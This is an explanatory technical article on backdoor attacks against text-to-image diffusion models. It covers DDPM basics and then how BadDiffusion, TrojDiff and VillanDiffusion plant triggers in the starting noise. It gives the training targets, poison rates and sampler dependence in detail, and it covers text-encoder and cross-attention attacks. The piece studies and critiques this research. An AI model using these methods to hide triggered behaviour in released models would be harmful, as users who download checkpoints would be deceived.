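# Backdoor attacks on text-to-image diffusion models

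## What is a backdoor in an image diffusion model?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt steers those steps. A backdoor in such a model is behaviour that somebody plants before release and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works as its users expect on every other input.

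Chou, Chen and Ho built one of the first examples in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022). They started from a public Google model that draws faces at 256 × 256 pixels and trained it further with a method called BadDiffusion. Someone who downloads the altered model and feeds it random noise gets good faces. But if they add an image of a pair of eyeglasses to the noise, the model draws the same picture of a cat every time, whatever the rest of the noise looks like.

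To see how one network can hold both behaviours, it helps to know how it draws anything at all.

### How a diffusion model draws

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that the early backdoor attacks target, usually shortened to DDPM. One half of it needs no learning. The forward process is a fixed rule that ruins a training image x_0 by mixing in a little Gaussian noise at each of T steps. There is a shortcut to any step t:

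x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a draw of standard Gaussian noise, the same size as the image. The number ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") sets how much of the image remains. It is the product of the factors α_s = 1 − β_s over all steps up to t, where β_s is the variance of the noise added at step s. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the weight on the original image, √ᾱ_t, is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, so the final result is practically pure Gaussian noise. The distribution at this last step is called the terminal distribution, and generation starts from it.

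The other half is the reverse process, which a network has to learn. The network, called the denoiser and written ε_θ, receives a noisy image x_t and the step number t and predicts the noise inside it. In DDPM it is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then expands it again. Each round of training picks a real image, a random step and a random ε, mixes them by the formula above, and penalises the squared error of the prediction, on average over all such draws:

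L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the training data. They then dropped the derivation's weights for the different steps because the simpler version gave better pictures.

To generate an image, one draws x_T from the Gaussian and works backwards from t = T to t = 1:

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

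Each step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and, except at the last step, adds a small amount of fresh noise z. This kind of procedure is called a sampler. Other samplers skip steps or leave out the fresh noise.

The loss tests the denoiser only on mixtures that the forward process produces, all of which end in noise with an average of zero. Noise with eyeglasses added to it falls outside that range, so clean training barely constrains what the network does with it. An attacker who controls training can choose that behavior with little effect on the faces the model normally generates.

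### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image system adds other components around the denoiser, and an attacker can target each one. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Running a denoiser hundreds of times over every pixel takes a lot of compute, so they first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. All the noising and denoising then happens on this grid.

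Suppose the prompt is "a dog on a beach". The text encoder splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a table of vectors, one row per token. Stable Diffusion borrowed its encoder ready-made from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which reads at most 77 tokens. Meanwhile the sampler fills the latent grid with Gaussian noise. At every step the denoiser then consults the prompt through its cross-attention layers, which compute

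Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, with Q = W_Q · φ(z_t), K = W_K · τ(y), V = W_V · τ(y).

In this formula, τ(y) is the text encoder's output for the prompt y, φ(z_t) is the denoiser's internal representation of the noisy latent z_t, with one row per position in the picture, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The three W matrices are learned. The layer compares each position's query with every token's key, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Each position then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. The key matrix W_K therefore governs which words affect a patch of the picture, and the value matrix W_V governs what those words contribute. Someone who edits these two matrices can change how the word "dog" affects the denoiser's output without changing the text encoder.

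After the last step the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

Recent latent diffusion models replace the U-Net with a transformer, and Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux process text tokens and image tokens with separate sets of weights (*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2025). Some models encode the prompt with T5-XXL, a much larger language model, to get past the 77-token limit. Security research has lagged behind these changes. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) ran its main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, which still use a U-Net, and added the transformer-based version 3.5 as a further check.

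### What sets a backdoor apart

Backdoors predate DDPM and began in classifiers, networks that assign each image a label. *BadNets* (2017) introduced the idea with a US street sign classifier that labeled stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker on them. The classifier passed its owner's validation tests, and the backdoor remained after retraining for another task, where the sticker still cut accuracy by 25% on average. An attacker can only push a classifier towards one of its labels. Because a generator has no fixed list of labels, the attacker instead chooses a target distribution, which is the whole range of images the trigger should produce.

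*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) defines a backdoor whose trigger is in the noise. The model must generate images from the ordinary data distribution when given clean noise, and from the target distribution when the noise contains the trigger. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) gives a definition for triggers in the prompt. Let f be the clean model, f′ the altered one, s a prompt and ρ the trigger. The attack succeeds if the malicious content appears in f′(s with ρ) with probability close to 1, while the difference between f(s) and f′(s) stays below a small bound.

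Adversarial prompts and jailbreaks can produce pictures similar to those from a backdoor, but they exploit weaknesses that the model already has. An adversarial prompt is an input crafted to make a clean model go wrong. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) distinguishes adversarial attacks, which change the input and leave the model's parameters alone, from backdoor attacks, which manipulate the training data or the training objective. A jailbreak is also a crafted input. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) separates it from other adversarial inputs by its purpose, which is to get unsafe content past a safety checker rather than merely to get a wrong result. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, does not work on a clean model. When Chou and colleagues gave the original Google model noise containing their eyeglasses trigger, its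 output did not come close to the target image of a cat.

Data poisoning is harder to separate from backdoors, because it is one way of planting them. Ordinary data poisoning needs no trigger. An attacker who adds enough wrongly captioned pictures to the training set might get a model that draws a cat for everyone who asks for a dog. With a backdoor, only dog prompts that contain the trigger produce the cat, so the fault is much harder to notice. Not every backdoor needs poisoned data. EvilEdit, an attack that rewrites weights in the cross-attention layers, uses none, according to *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares nine attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, has separate entries for backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning and prompt injection, and lists model poisoning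 as a supply-chain attack. A doctored model on a download site fits both backdoor poisoning and model poisoning.

### The attacker, the user and the checks between them

Most of the literature assumes roughly the scenario that Chou and colleagues describe. Training a large model is expensive, so a user downloads a checkpoint, the file of trained weights, from a third party. The publisher describes it as trained on a certain dataset. The user generates some images, computes the usual quality scores, and accepts the model if the scores are as good as advertised. The attacker is the publisher, who may change the training data, the loss and the training settings, or fine-tune somebody else's clean checkpoint. Chou and colleagues cite Waifu Diffusion, which was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, as evidence that people already use models fine-tuned by third parties. Truong and colleagues add that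 open platforms such as Hugging Face make altered models easy to spread.

*Tuning Just Enough* (2026) assumes an attacker with less control, who can fine-tune one or more of a system's text encoders but cannot modify the other components and has never seen the encoders' original training data. Once the system is running, this attacker can only put the trigger into a prompt.

The danger of a backdoor depends partly on how its trigger reaches the model. A noise trigger requires someone to control the starting noise, or the input image if the model repairs damaged photographs. This limits the attack, since most people let their software draw the noise. A prompt trigger only has to appear in the text prompt. The attacks in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* use an invisible zero-width character, a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o", the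 sentence "I like this photo." and the ordinary phrases "beautiful cat" and "cool car". The invisible character almost always has to come from an accomplice or a copied prompt, whereas anybody might type "beautiful cat" by chance.

The attacker in all these versions has the same two goals. Utility is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, and it has to stay high or the user will reject the download. Specificity is how reliably triggered inputs produce the target. Three measures come up constantly:

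- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures utility by comparing the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real images, using features from an image classifier; lower is better.
- Mean squared error (MSE) measures specificity when the target is one fixed picture, as the average squared difference between the pixels of the triggered output and those of the target; lower means a more exact copy.
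- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered outputs that a judge, usually a classifier or a vision-language model, counts as matching the target.

The face model shows how the first two work together. The original had an FID of 8.43, and its output from eyeglasses noise had an MSE of 0.385 to the cat picture. Chou and colleagues then fine-tuned it with the backdoor in a fifth of the training examples (a poison rate of 20%), and the MSE fell to 0.00326. The FID also improved, to 7.43, possibly because of the further training on faces. A user who compared the two models by FID alone would have picked the backdoored one.

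This is also why a user cannot rule out a backdoor by checking clean quality, however carefully. The starting noise for a colour image of this size is 196,608 random numbers, and the chance that they match a pair of eyeglasses by accident is negligible. Normal test prompts are just as unlikely to contain a zero-width character. The scores also have weaknesses, especially ASR, which depends on the judge.

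### What the attacker can ask for, and where the trigger goes in

A fixed cat picture is the simplest target and the easiest to measure. Chen and colleagues also trained models to generate new, varied images from a class when the trigger is present. Lin and colleagues sort the targets of later attacks into five kinds, most of which leave part of the requested picture intact.

| Target | What the triggered model draws | Example |
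| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed image | One chosen picture, every time | The cat in place of a face |
| Known class | Varied images from one class in the training data | One category of an object dataset |
| Outside class | Varied images from a class that the clean training data lacks | A new category added for the attack |
| Patch | The requested picture with a pattern stamped on it or blended over it | A small image in one corner |
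| Added object | The requested picture plus something extra | A dog and a zebra instead of a dog |
| Replaced object | The requested scene with one thing swapped | A cat where the prompt asks for a dog |
| Style | The requested content in another look | A black-and-white photograph |

The effects in the lower rows of the table are harder to notice in use. A cat in place of a face is clearly a malfunction, but a user could mistake a black-and-white picture for a quirk of the model.

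Attackers have targeted four points in the system. One is the starting noise, where the trigger is a pattern in the noise. The attacker must also retrain the denoiser, because the response to the trigger has to be stored in its weights. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff (Chen et al.) both work this way, and neither involves a prompt.

Planting a backdoor in the text encoder takes less work, because the encoder is a separate component that an attacker can swap. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes how an attacker can fine-tune the encoder until a prompt with the trigger produces nearly the same vectors as a description of the target, and then put it back in front of an unmodified denoiser. The denoiser works normally and generates the target from the vectors it receives.

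An attacker can also leave the text encoder unchanged and alter how the denoiser processes the encoder's output. BadT2I does this by training the denoiser further, so that the trigger changes its noise prediction. EvilEdit calculates new cross-attention matrices directly, without training.

The last of the four points of attack is the training data. The attacker never handles the model and only contributes doctored images or captions, hoping that someone else's ordinary training run will train the backdoor into the model. This requires the least access of the four and gives the attacker the least control over what the model learns.

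## How does a trigger in the starting noise lead to the attacker's images?

The attacker trains the same denoiser to reverse two forward processes. The ordinary process adds noise to photographs until only Gaussian noise is left. The other gradually turns the attacker's target into noise that contains the trigger. The starting noise determines which process the denoiser reverses, so starting from noise with the trigger produces the attacker's target.

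BadDiffusion (December 2022) and TrojDiff (March 2023) are the two founding attacks of this kind. They construct the extra process differently, so only BadDiffusion works with the user's ordinary sampling software.

### BadDiffusion's shifted process

In the ordinary forward process nothing takes the place of the fading image. Chou and colleagues fill the gap with the trigger. If y is the target picture and r is the trigger image, their process is

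x'_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The weights on y and r always add up to one, so the cat fades into the eyeglasses as the noise grows. At the last step almost nothing of y remains, and x'_T is noise of the usual strength centred on r.

A substitution shows that a normal denoiser can reverse this. Subtract the trigger from every state and call the result u_t = x'_t − r. Then

u_t = √ᾱ_t · (y − r) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

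This is the ordinary DDPM formula for an image that happens to be y − r. The standard result for the reverse process therefore applies to u: if the noise ε is known, the average of the previous state is

u_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [u_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε]

Adding r back on both sides gives the step that the attacker needs:

x'_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [x'_t − (1 − √α_t) · r − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε]

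The ordinary sampler performs this same step except for the middle term, which removes a small part of the trigger each time. The attacker cannot count on the user's software to subtract it. But the ordinary step does contain one quantity under the attacker's control, which is the network's output, and the missing subtraction can go in there. Setting the two steps equal and solving for the output gives

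ε + [(1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)] · r

The attacker trains the network to predict this quantity on poisoned examples and plain ε on clean ones. Since 1 − α_t equals (1 − √α_t)(1 + √α_t), the fraction simplifies to √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 + √α_t), which is about half the weight on the noise. With the usual 1,000-step schedule, the fraction grows from 0.005 at the first step to 0.5 at the last.

Later in their paper, Chou and colleagues give r the weight √(1 − ᾱ_t), which contradicts their definition of the process. But their training target, which is the same as the one above, follows from the definition.

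The attack does not change the sampler, so running the standard DDPM procedure from triggered noise produces the attacker's target. However, the backdoor often fails if the software clips the predicted image to the valid pixel range at every step.

In training, however, r is a clean photograph with the trigger pasted over part of it, so the poisoned process ends in a noisy face wearing the eyeglasses. At generation time, the attacker starts from only the eyeglasses and noise. The attack still works despite this mismatch, presumably because the eyeglasses are the only part of r that all the poisoned examples share. Training on photographs also suits a model that repairs damaged pictures. In a test on small images with three kinds of damage, a backdoored model still repaired pictures without the trigger, and it produced the target when the damaged picture contained a stop sign.

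### A one-pixel example

This example uses a single pixel on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The target is white, y = 1, and the trigger is black, r = −1. The values ᾱ_t = 0.25 and α_t = 0.98 keep the arithmetic simple, but they are not a pair from the real schedule.

The weight on the target is √0.25 = 0.5, and the weight on the trigger is also 0.5. The pixel's mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and its standard deviation is √0.75 = 0.866. The factor in front of r is (1 − 0.98995) × 0.866 / 0.02 = 0.435. Since r is −1, the network must output ε − 0.435.

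Now suppose that the noise in this pixel happens to be zero, so that the pixel's value is exactly 0. With an output of −0.435, the ordinary sampler moves the pixel to

(1/0.98995) × [0 + (0.02/0.866) × 0.435] = 0.010

That is also the mean of the poisoned process one step earlier, where the target's weight is 0.505 and the trigger's is 0.495. If the network had output the true noise, which is zero, the pixel would have stayed at 0, slightly short of that mean, and the same shortfall would recur at every step. The backdoor consists of hundreds of small errors in the network's noise predictions, all in the direction that turns black into white.

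### Why one pixel is not enough

The example doesn't explain what makes the network subtract 0.435. A pixel value of 0 is also common in clean training, where the target is ε alone. When the same input has several possible targets, a network trained on squared error learns to output their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Given only one pixel, it would output a compromise that spoils both the clean and the backdoored behaviour.

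Triggered noise is easier to distinguish from clean noise when the trigger shifts many pixels. At the last step, clean noise is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel, and triggered noise is centred on r with the same spread. If r shifts a single pixel by 1, the best cutoff, halfway between the centres, misclassifies 31% of cases. If r shifts 100 pixels by 1 each, the centres are √100 = 10 apart, but the noise along the line joining them still has a standard deviation of 1. The halfway cutoff is then 5 standard deviations from either centre and fails about once in 3.5 million cases.

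Real triggers are bigger than that. Chou and colleagues used a grey box of 14 × 14 pixels on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs. Each pixel has three colour values, so the box covers 588 numbers. Shifting each by only 0.4 would put the centres almost 10 standard deviations apart.

This account predicts that small triggers work badly, and small grey boxes did. With a hat as the target image, the error (MSE) rose from 0.013 for an 18 × 18 box to 0.233 for a 4 × 4 box, close to the 0.241 of a model without a backdoor. For the same target, the error also rose with the other trigger, a stop sign, but much less steeply, from 0.098 to 0.166. Chou and colleagues nevertheless describe the stop sign as unaffected by size.

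As generation goes on, the trigger (the eyeglasses) fades from the picture and the target (the cat) starts to show. The half-formed cat then indicates which process the network is reversing as well as the eyeglasses did.

Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, offer independent evidence that denoisers learn patterns in the noise. They replaced the training noise with streams of numbers that had the right bell-shaped distribution but a hidden order, and replaced the training photographs with random values so that the images could not help prediction. In this set-up, the lowest possible prediction error on patternless noise is about 0.184. Networks trained on an ordered stream could get below that on noise from the same source, but did worse than 0.184 on ordinary noise. Shuffling the stream, which keeps every value but destroys the order, removed most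 of the advantage. A network trained on ordinary noise gained nothing from ordered noise at test time, just as a trigger has no effect on a clean model.

Deng and colleagues also interpret TrojDiff's trigger as a learned cue for the target images. They did not train a backdoor themselves, and their models were small.

### How much poisoned training it takes

The poison rate matters a great deal in real training runs because they are finite. It should hardly matter for an ideal network, which could produce the right output for triggered noise even if such examples were rare, as long as that noise was unmistakable.

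Chou and colleagues tested two triggers and five targets on CIFAR-10. They either fine-tuned a public model for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) or trained a new one from scratch for 400. Besides MSE they reported SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. These are the results for the grey box and the hat:

| Training | Poison rate | FID on clean noise | MSE to the hat | SSIM to the hat |
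| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original public model | 0% | 14.83 | 0.241 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned | 20% | 8.89 | 0.000012 | 1.00 |
| From scratch | 5% | 18.01 | 0.000003 | 1.00 |
| From scratch | 20% | 19.53 | 0.000002 | 1.00 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a 5% poison rate is enough in most settings, but their fine-tuning results do not support this. Across the ten pairs of trigger and target, SSIM at 5% ranged from 0.27 to 0.65, so the target appeared only partly or only some of the time. At 10% it was between 0.92 and 0.99, and at 20% the copies were nearly exact. Results at 5% were also erratic. The grey box trigger and hat target have an MSE of 0.158 in one part of the paper and 0.073 in another.

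Training from scratch succeeded at 5%, but the clean images were worse. It is hard to tell whether the backdoor caused this, because the tables include no clean model trained from scratch for comparison.

The attack's success seems to depend on the total number of poisoned examples the network trains on. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 50 epochs at a 5% poisoning rate amount to 125,000 poisoned examples, and 10 epochs at 20% to 100,000. The errors for the hat are similar, at 0.073 and 0.084. Twenty epochs at 20% and 50 epochs at 10% amount to 200,000 and 250,000 examples, and both give an error of about 0.007. Training from scratch at 5% adds up to a million, which would explain why it worked. An attacker who controls the training can make up for poisoning only a small share of the data by training for longer.

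Raising the poison rate can make the attack easier to notice. At a rate of 90%, the models with the grey-box trigger had FIDs between 12 and 55 on clean noise, bad enough for a user to notice in most cases. With the stop-sign trigger, the FID stayed between 7 and 8 at the same rate. Chou and colleagues suspect that very simple triggers make training collapse more easily.

On the larger CelebA-HQ faces, they fine-tuned for 100 epochs, and 20% was enough for the eyeglasses and the cat but not for a grey box and a hat. With the box and hat, the error was still 0.066 at 20%, compared with 0.252 for the clean model, and fell to 0.001 at 30%. Each face result comes from a single training run.

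Later work confirms that success depends steeply on the poison rate. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) retested VillanDiffusion, the successor to BadDiffusion, on CIFAR-10, and the attack succeeded 38% of the time with 5% of the data poisoned and 96% with 10%. The paper's own attack, which calculates a trigger for the particular model instead of using a stop sign, succeeded more than 85% of the time with only 0.5% poisoned. The high poison rates needed in 2022 were therefore due to the use of arbitrary triggers and are not required for noise triggers in general.

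### TrojDiff's blended noise

BadDiffusion adds the trigger on top of full-strength noise. Chen and colleagues thought this unsafe, because diffusion models expect their inputs to stay roughly within a fixed range. They blend the two instead. With a trigger image δ and a blending number γ between 0 and 1, the starting noise is

(1 − γ) · δ + γ · ε

In most of their experiments γ is 0.6 and δ is a picture of Hello Kitty, so the input is 40% Hello Kitty and 60% noise. Writing μ for (1 − γ)δ, the terminal distribution is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance γ². The forward process that leads there is

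x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (μ + γε)

TrojDiff's formula is the ordinary one with μ + γε in place of ε, so the trigger's weight stays in constant proportion to the noise's. In BadDiffusion, the trigger's weight instead grows by as much as the target's shrinks. At step 100 of the usual schedule, TrojDiff already gives its trigger μ a weight of 0.32, while BadDiffusion gives its trigger r a weight of 0.05.

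To define the process one step at a time, Chen and colleagues need to know how much of μ to add at each step. They call this amount k_t:

x_t = √α_t · x_(t−1) + k_t · μ + √(1 − α_t) · γε

They write that they could not find a formula for k_t and compute it numerically, from the first step to the last. There is a simple one. Before the step, the weight on μ is √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)). The step multiplies it by √α_t and adds k_t, and the result has to be √(1 − ᾱ_t). Hence

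k_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) − √α_t · √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1))

This reproduces the values in their recursion, starting with k_1 = √(1 − ᾱ_1).

The training target is plain ε for clean and poisoned examples alike, which is simpler than in BadDiffusion. The complication moves to the sampler. To estimate the clean image from a noisy one, the sampler has to undo the mixing:

x_0 = [x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (μ + γ · ε_θ)] / √ᾱ_t

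An ordinary sampler has no μ or γ in this line. For the same white target pixel, with a black trigger, γ = 0.6 and ᾱ_t = 0.25, μ is −0.4. If ε is zero, the noisy pixel is 0.5 − 0.866 × 0.4 = 0.154. The altered sampler adds back the 0.346 that the trigger subtracted, divides by 0.5 and gets the correct value, 1. The ordinary sampler divides 0.154 by 0.5 and gets 0.31, because it doesn't remove the trigger's effect first.

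Chen and colleagues therefore need two samplers. The user runs the standard one on clean noise and notices nothing. The attacker runs an altered one, which subtracts μ and scales both the predicted noise and the fresh noise by γ. Chen and colleagues derive versions of the altered sampler for DDPM and for DDIM, a faster sampler that skips most of the steps.

This makes the attack harder to use than BadDiffusion, because the attacker must run the model personally or supply the generation code along with the weights, rather than just give someone triggered noise.

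The need for a special sampler comes from how diffusion models treat noise. *TrojFlow* (Qi and Xu, 2024) showed this using flow models, a close relative of diffusion models that includes Stable Diffusion 3. Flow models can learn to move samples from any starting distribution to any other. Qi and Xu trained one to turn ordinary noise into ordinary pictures and noise containing a Hello Kitty trigger into pictures of horses, with the same sampler for both. A classifier recognised 94.1% of the triggered outputs as horses.

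### Redirecting to a class instead of a picture

Chou and colleagues always used one fixed picture as the target. Their derivation would also work if y were a new random picture each time, since the substitution only subtracts r, but they did not test that. Chen and colleagues did, with TrojDiff and three kinds of target:

- a class inside the training data: horses for CIFAR-10, and for the face dataset CelebA, smiling faces with heavy makeup and a slightly open mouth
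- a class outside it: handwritten eights from MNIST, a collection of digits
- one image: a picture of Mickey Mouse

When the target is a class already in the training data, the attacker needs no additional images. Training uses the horses in the dataset twice, once in the clean process and once in the triggered one. For the other two targets, the attacker adds the eights or the Mickey Mouse image to the training data.

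When the target is a single image, such as Mickey Mouse, the denoiser predicts that image whenever it detects the trigger, so the random part of the starting noise, γε, has no effect on the result. When the target is a class, such as horses, detecting the trigger only narrows the prediction to horses. The denoiser then predicts an average of all the possible horse images, weighted by how well each one fits the noisy input. Early in generation nearly all of them fit, so the prediction is a blur. As the noise falls with each step, fewer horses remain plausible, and the picture sharpens into one of them, which γε determines.

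The class attack therefore hides a conditional generator inside the ordinary one. Later comparisons have tended to leave this attack out. For example, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues lists TrojDiff only among the attacks that produce a fixed image.

To measure success with a class, Chen and colleagues used ASR, with a classifier as the judge, and a second score called attack precision. This is the share of outputs that fall within the region covered by real training pictures of the target class, as measured by a neural network's features. For comparison they scored genuine test pictures from the class in the same way. The results for DDPM, with attack precision first and ASR second, were:

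| Model and target | Genuine test pictures | Hello Kitty trigger | White-square trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, horses | 73.20% / 90.00% | 79.00% / 90.10% | 72.70% / 79.30% |
| CelebA, one class of faces | 71.92% / 89.62% | 84.70% / 96.90% | 82.10% / 92.40% |
| CIFAR-10, handwritten eights | 77.00% / 99.43% | 75.50% / 99.30% | 75.30% / 99.80% |
| CelebA, handwritten eights | 77.21% / 99.59% | 71.30% / 99.20% | 73.30% / 99.70% |

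With DDIM, the scores were similar or a little lower. For the class outside the data, average ASR was above 98% on both datasets with both samplers, and the lowest single result was 97.60%. High ASR is easier to get for the eights than for the horses because nothing else these models draw looks like a handwritten digit.

Oddly, generated faces score 13 points higher than genuine ones on precision and 7 points higher on ASR. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the outputs resemble the training pictures even more closely than the test pictures do. That may be right, but neither score measures variety. A model that repeatedly drew the same typical horse would score very well on both. Their printed samples do vary, but they give no figure for how much of the class the backdoor covers. The CelebA classifier is also a weak basis for these scores, with a test accuracy of 80%.

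The evidence is clearer for the single-image attack. On CIFAR-10 with DDPM, the MSE between the generated images and the Mickey Mouse target was between 0.00001 and 0.000015, and the highest MSE across both datasets and samplers was 0.0006.

The backdoor had little effect on image quality when the trigger was absent. TrojDiff tested this with a better control than BadDiffusion did, a second model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on clean data alone. On CIFAR-10, the control had an FID of 4.60, and the backdoored DDPM models scored between 4.59 and 4.81. All of these are worse than the 3.18 of the public model they started from. That loss comes from the training code rather than the backdoor, since a clean model trained from scratch with the same code reached only 5.23.

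The backdoor took tens of thousands of training steps to form. For horses with DDIM, the attack success rate was 0% after 20,000 steps and 85.9% after 50,000, and it levelled off at around 100,000.

### How much noise the trigger must leave

The blending number γ can be too high or too low. In the horse experiments, the attack success rate was highest at γ = 0.6. At 0.9, where the Hello Kitty trigger makes up only a tenth of the input, the rate fell to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM, and some outputs were not horses. At 0.3, traces of the trigger remained in the outputs.

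The losses at γ = 0.9 probably occur because the network learns the faint difference between triggered and clean noise less reliably in the training it gets. Chen and colleagues instead attribute them to overlap, saying the two look too similar for the network to tell apart, but they hardly overlap even at this setting. A CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 values. In clean noise, the average of their squares is 1, give or take 0.03. In triggered noise, it is at most about 0.82, because the blending also weakens the noise. A perfect observer could separate the two by this average alone.

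The white-square trigger shows the other limit more clearly. γ is 1 outside the square, which leaves the noise there untouched, and 0.1 inside, which makes the square almost white. Setting γ to 0 inside the square makes it perfectly white but damages the attack. For handwritten eights on CIFAR-10, attack precision dropped from 75.3% to 40.1%, and a grey patch appeared in the corner of the pictures. The error for Mickey Mouse rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024.

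The grey patch seems to come from the altered sampler's formula, which multiplies the network's prediction by γ. Where γ is 0, the network has no influence on the pixel, so the estimate of the clean image stays close to its starting value of 0, which is mid-grey on the model's scale from −1 to 1. With only 10% noise in the square, the network can change those pixels again, and the patch disappears. This explanation is simpler than Chen and colleagues' argument that pixels without randomness cannot turn into varied outputs. Their argument also does not account for the Mickey Mouse target, which is always the same image.

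## Does a noise trigger still work with other samplers, noise schedules and hidden patterns?

BadDiffusion needs no special software, but its derivation assumes the original DDPM sampler. Most image software uses faster samplers that need only a few dozen steps. Many of these add no fresh noise, and BadDiffusion fails with those. Six months later, *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), by the same researchers, fixed this by deriving a more general attack that accounts for both the sampler and the noise schedule.

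### One process for many noise schedules

A noise schedule sets how fast the picture fades and how fast the noise grows. DDPM shrinks the picture while it adds noise. Score-based models, a closely related family, keep the picture at full strength and add noise until it drowns the picture. Chou and colleagues cover both by leaving the weights open:

x'_t = â(t) · y + ρ̂(t) · r + b̂(t) · ε

As before, y is the target picture, r the trigger image and ε standard Gaussian noise. The mean of x'_t is therefore â(t) · y + ρ̂(t) · r, and its standard deviation is b̂(t). The model's schedule fixes â and b̂. The attacker chooses ρ̂, which must rise from about 0, where only the target is left, to about 1, where the trigger is added to the noise at full strength. TrojDiff does not fit this scheme because its triggered noise is weaker than clean noise.

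A single step of the process is

x'_t = k_t · x'_(t−1) + h_t · r + w_t · ε

with k_t = â(t)/â(t−1), h_t = ρ̂(t) − k_t · ρ̂(t−1) and w_t² = b̂(t)² − k_t² · b̂(t−1)². To reverse it with an unmodified sampler, the network has to output the following on triggered inputs:

ε − [2H(t) / ((1 + ζ) · G(t)²)] · r

The number ζ is the randomness of the sampler. It is 1 for a sampler that adds the full amount of fresh noise (an SDE sampler, after "stochastic differential equation") and 0 for one that adds none (an ODE sampler, after "ordinary differential equation"). H and G take up several lines in the paper, but they simplify to H(t) = −h_t/k_t and G(t)² = w_t²/(k_t · b̂(t)). The output then becomes

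ε + [2/(1 + ζ)] · [h_t · b̂(t)/w_t²] · r

The main text omits a square from a coefficient used in H, so the derivation in the appendix is the better place to start when checking this.

BadDiffusion is the case with weights √ᾱ_t on the target, 1 − √ᾱ_t on the trigger and √(1 − ᾱ_t) on the noise. These weights give h_t = 1 − √α_t and w_t² = 1 − α_t. With ζ = 1, the factor multiplying r is (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 − α_t), the same as in BadDiffusion's training target. With ζ = 0, it is twice as large.

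### Why BadDiffusion fails without fresh noise

At each step, an SDE sampler removes about twice as much noise as it needs to, then adds fresh noise back. An ODE sampler removes only what it needs to, so the same network prediction changes the image about half as much. For ordinary noise, both samplers remove the same net amount. But BadDiffusion's correction for the trigger is part of the network's prediction, so an ODE sampler applies only about half of that correction.

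In the one-pixel example from the previous section, the pixel had to move from 0 to 0.010, and an output of −0.435 achieved this with the DDPM sampler. With the version of DDIM without randomness, the same output moves the pixel only to 0.005. Moving it to 0.010 requires an output of −0.870.

Chou and colleagues tested this with the DDIM sampler, whose setting η controls the amount of fresh noise, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as DDPM). The trigger was a stop sign, the target was the hat and the poison rate was 20%. A model without a backdoor has an error (MSE) of about 0.241 on this task.

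| η | Error with BadDiffusion | Error with VillanDiffusion, trained for ζ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.146 |

The main text of the paper states this result backwards, with BadDiffusion working at η = 0 and failing at η = 1. The tables and the discussion in the appendix agree with the theory.

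However, the theory does not explain why BadDiffusion's error in the table is as high at η = 0.8 as at η = 0. Since ζ corresponds to η², BadDiffusion supplies about 82% of the correction it needs at η = 0.8, so we would expect at least partial success.

The new version does not work with every sampler either. The attacker has to choose ζ during training, and a backdoor trained for ODE samplers (ζ = 0) mostly fails when the user picks a sampler with full randomness. The attacker rarely knows what software the victim will run and so has to guess, but ζ = 0 is a reasonable guess because fast samplers are popular.

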